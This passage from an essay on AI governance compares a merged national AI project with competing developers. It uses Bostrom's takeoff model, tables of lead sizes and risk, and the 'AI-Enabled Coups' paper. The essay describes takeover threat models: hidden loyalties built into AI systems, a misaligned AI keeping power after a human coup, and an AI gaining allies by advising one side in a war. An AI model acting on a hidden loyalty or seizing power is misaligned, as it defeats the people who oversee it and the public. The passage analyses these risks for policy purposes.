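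Forethought says its guess could be wrong if separate companies are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to stop them from racing, or if China lacks the chips to respond. It could also be wrong if someone designs a single project with effective checks, although Forethought has not seen a convincing design.

Forethought's guess also depends on how likely an accident is. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who starts from the 75 percent in Gan's main example should care much more about reducing racing, and could accept the rest of Forethought's analysis and still favour a merger.

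Some people think a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if advanced AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Rising costs would therefore reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

One project could also end up in charge without a merger if its lead grew into a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom equates with the power to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use the term "decisive strategic advantage", but that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe similar kinds of superiority.

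Whether a lead can grow that large depends on how AI improves. Bostrom describes this with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving AI. Once AI can do AI research, a more capable system also does more of that work, which improves it faster.

This alone doesn't make the leader's advantage grow. If the AI supplies all the effort and the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its capability doubles at regular intervals. If that interval is six months, a leader three months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If each improvement is harder than the last, the leader's relative advantage can shrink.

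The advantage grows if improvements also get easier. In Bostrom's illustration, capability I doubles every 18 months until the AI contributes as much effort as people do, a point he calls the crossover. After that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = (c + I) × I,

where c is the effort that people supply. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold before 18 months are up. The next table applies this formula to a leader and a follower three months behind it on the same path, with capability at the crossover set to 1.

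| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| 15 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 times |
| 17 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 times |
| 17.9 | 259 | 7.9 | 33 times |

For more than a year the two projects look fairly evenly matched, and then the leader pulls away within weeks. The lead is still three months, so if nobody interfered, the follower would reach the leader's position three months later. But the leader might use those months to disable the follower.

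The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, but Bostrom notes that growth would slow as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. Nobody knows whether real AI research will get easier or harder as AI takes it over.

### What could hold the leader back

Even a very capable project starts out small compared with the rest of the world. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on this subject, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. That would be roughly 12 percent of world output in 2017, which was about $81 trillion. Christiano thought a state was more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize the world's. He accepted that very fast and unexpected progress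 could change this.

The leading companies are now much larger than Christiano's example. Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI was ten times that budget. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies that would otherwise stop it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the copying and theft that shorten a lead could also keep it from becoming decisive. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the similar view that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader and that coalitions will balance its advantage.

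But a leader can form coalitions too. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, commenters compared a decisive advantage to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. One objected that local rebels had done much of the fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies in the same way, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Copying may also get harder as the gap widens, because a follower may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. Bostrom compares such a follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind to shelter from the wind behind the riders in front.

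Forethought proposes rules to stop a lead from becoming decisive. Outsiders would oversee how the leading project trains and uses its AI, and the project would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

If effective computing power doubles every three months, as in the earlier calculation about chip controls, a tenfold gap is a lead of about ten months. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same gap would be a lead of little more than three months. The rule would keep the leader from becoming far more capable than everyone else, but would leave the leader less time for safety work when progress was fastest. It would also put powerful models in more hands, which makes theft and misuse more likely.

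Forethought thinks measures like these could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments carried them out well, but it still expects the leading project to be hugely powerful.

### Three routes to a coup

Taking over one country doesn't require an advantage over the whole world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work would remove that obstacle.

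The three routes they describe depend on a lead to different degrees.

| Route | How it works | Does it need a lead over rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person | No, as long as the AI is good enough to replace them |
| Secret loyalty | People in an AI project build in a hidden loyalty, and the system acts on it after the army or government has adopted it | Not strictly, but a lead helps the project win those customers and leaves fewer experts able to find the flaw |
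| Exclusive access | A few people use abilities that nobody else has in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking | Yes, or at least a large gap between what insiders and everyone else can use |

Shortening the lead would do little to block the first route. A president could buy the necessary systems from several equally advanced companies, and a country far behind the frontier could take this route too. The best protection is a rule that government AI must obey the law rather than a particular person. A lead matters most for exclusive access, and even a short lead doesn't rule that out if all the leading companies keep their strongest models private.

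*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself. It argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how people could lose one of those corrections, the refusal of soldiers and officials to cooperate. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the loss might last because automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the support of the public or the wider elite.

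A human coup could also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI enabled coups*, the paper's forum version, argues that anyone attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to supervise those systems. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. This would be harder to stop if the project had no close rivals, because no other developer would have an AI of similar strength to detect or resist it.

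### Safeguards that leave the lead alone

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to give their systems rules against helping with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and share the best ones with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The rules and tests would not shorten a lead, since a developer could be a year ahead and still let outside auditors check its models for hidden loyalties. But sharing capabilities can let rivals catch up. A project could still give courts and legislators its best model without giving competitors the weights. Buying from several suppliers works only if at least two have good enough models, and a merger would make that impossible within the West.

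If governments do create a single project, Forethought suggests limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies.

These limits would be easier to abandon than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, but a single project would share its models only because a policy required it to. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. Those checks would have to hold after the project had become strong enough to resist them, so governments would need to put them in place before the merger.

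### A lead that is neither zero nor unlimited

A longer lead may reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk that somebody seizes power. If so, the best length depends on how fast each risk changes as the lead grows. The following example uses invented probabilities.

Suppose a developer with no lead has a 40 percent chance of causing a fatal accident. A careful leader uses its lead for safety work, and each year of lead halves that chance. Under weak oversight, each month of lead also adds one percentage point to the chance that a few people permanently seize power. With a lead of L months, the chance of avoiding both disasters is

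(1 − 0.4 × 2^(−L/12)) × (1 − 0.01 × L).

The table compares this leader with two others. One has strong oversight, so each month adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of a seizure of power. The other is careless and does no extra safety work, so its accident risk stays at 40 percent.

| Lead | Careful leader, weak oversight | Careful leader, strong oversight | Careless leader, weak oversight |
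|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 months | 67% | 71% | 56% |
| 1 year | 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 2 years | 68% | 85% | 46% |
| 3 years | 61% | 86% | 38% |
| 4 years | 51% | 86% | 31% |

The best lead for the careful leader is about 15 months under weak oversight and just over three years under strong oversight. For the careless leader, the best lead is zero, because a lead adds to its power without improving safety. Zero would also be best for the careful leader if each month of lead added more than about four points to the risk of a seizure of power.

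The same formula gives a rough estimate of a merger's effects. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its domestic rival, and a merged project would be seven months ahead of China. With a careful leader and weak oversight, the longer lead raises the chance of a good outcome from 63 to 68 percent. But a merger also removes domestic competitors that could expose or resist a seizure of power. If that doubled the risk of a seizure, from 7 to 14 percent, the gain would disappear. In effect, Forethought guesses that the loss from concentrated power would probably be larger than the gain in safety.

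In the example, a seizure of power is as bad as a fatal accident. If it destroyed only half the value of the future, the best lead under weak oversight would rise from 15 months to about 26. How bad it would be depends partly on who takes power. A ruler who didn't care about other people at all might give them nothing, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that in an extremely rich world, even one who cared only slightly could give everyone an excellent standard of living at little personal cost.

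But good living standards would not give people back control over their lives. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none, even though both options give power over one life on average. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people have a selfish reason to want power to stay widely spread.

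### When nobody is in front

Keeping several developers at a similar level also has dangers. If each of five independent projects had a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real projects would share methods and mistakes, so their failures would not be independent. But if one uncontrolled system is enough to kill everyone, each additional project still adds risk.

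Bostrom and colleagues worry about what rivals might do even if each keeps control of its AI. Superintelligence could help somebody invent a cheap, easily built weapon that can destroy humanity. Stopping every group from making one might take worldwide surveillance and far closer cooperation than governments have ever managed. Competition could also weaken protections that nobody wants to lose, because any country that kept them would fall behind. Bostrom and colleagues therefore see a case for paths on which some actor has a decisive strategic advantage that it could use, if necessary, to stabilise the world.

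They want somebody to be able to impose order if that is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't conclude that one actor should rule, and they also list ways in which advanced AI could concentrate wealth and power. But an actor strong enough to stop every other country from building a doomsday weapon could also use that strength for many other purposes, and may decide for itself when the emergency is over.

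The worked example left out these dangers of a balance of power. Suppose equal powers also have a 20 percent chance of ending in war or in competition that nobody can control, and each year of lead halves that chance. The best lead for a careful leader under weak oversight then rises from 15 months to about 20 months. If a longer lead instead made sabotage or war with China more likely, the best lead would be shorter.

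Recent studies treat both problems as serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about racing between developers or states and the concentration of power as separate risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing is likely to increase secrecy, which would make it harder to debate the risks publicly. Secrecy would also help anyone planning to misuse exclusive access.

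Some proposals from 2026 try to avoid both dangers. The AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China slowdown would keep several companies in several countries working towards superintelligence. According to Axios, the group expects the extra time to help with both concentrated power and loss of control. If the agreement broke down, however, the companies would be closely matched and racing again.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead explores a joint project run by several governments. One model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran a shared network of communications satellites from the 1960s. Discussing the series, Forethought describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. The series also considers which countries would join an American-led coalition and how they would vote.

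Giving other governments real votes could make it harder for an American president or the project's director to take control. But the United States would have to give up some control over a technology in which it leads, and its partners would need a way to enforce their votes if the United States later ignored them. A coalition without China would also still be racing against China.
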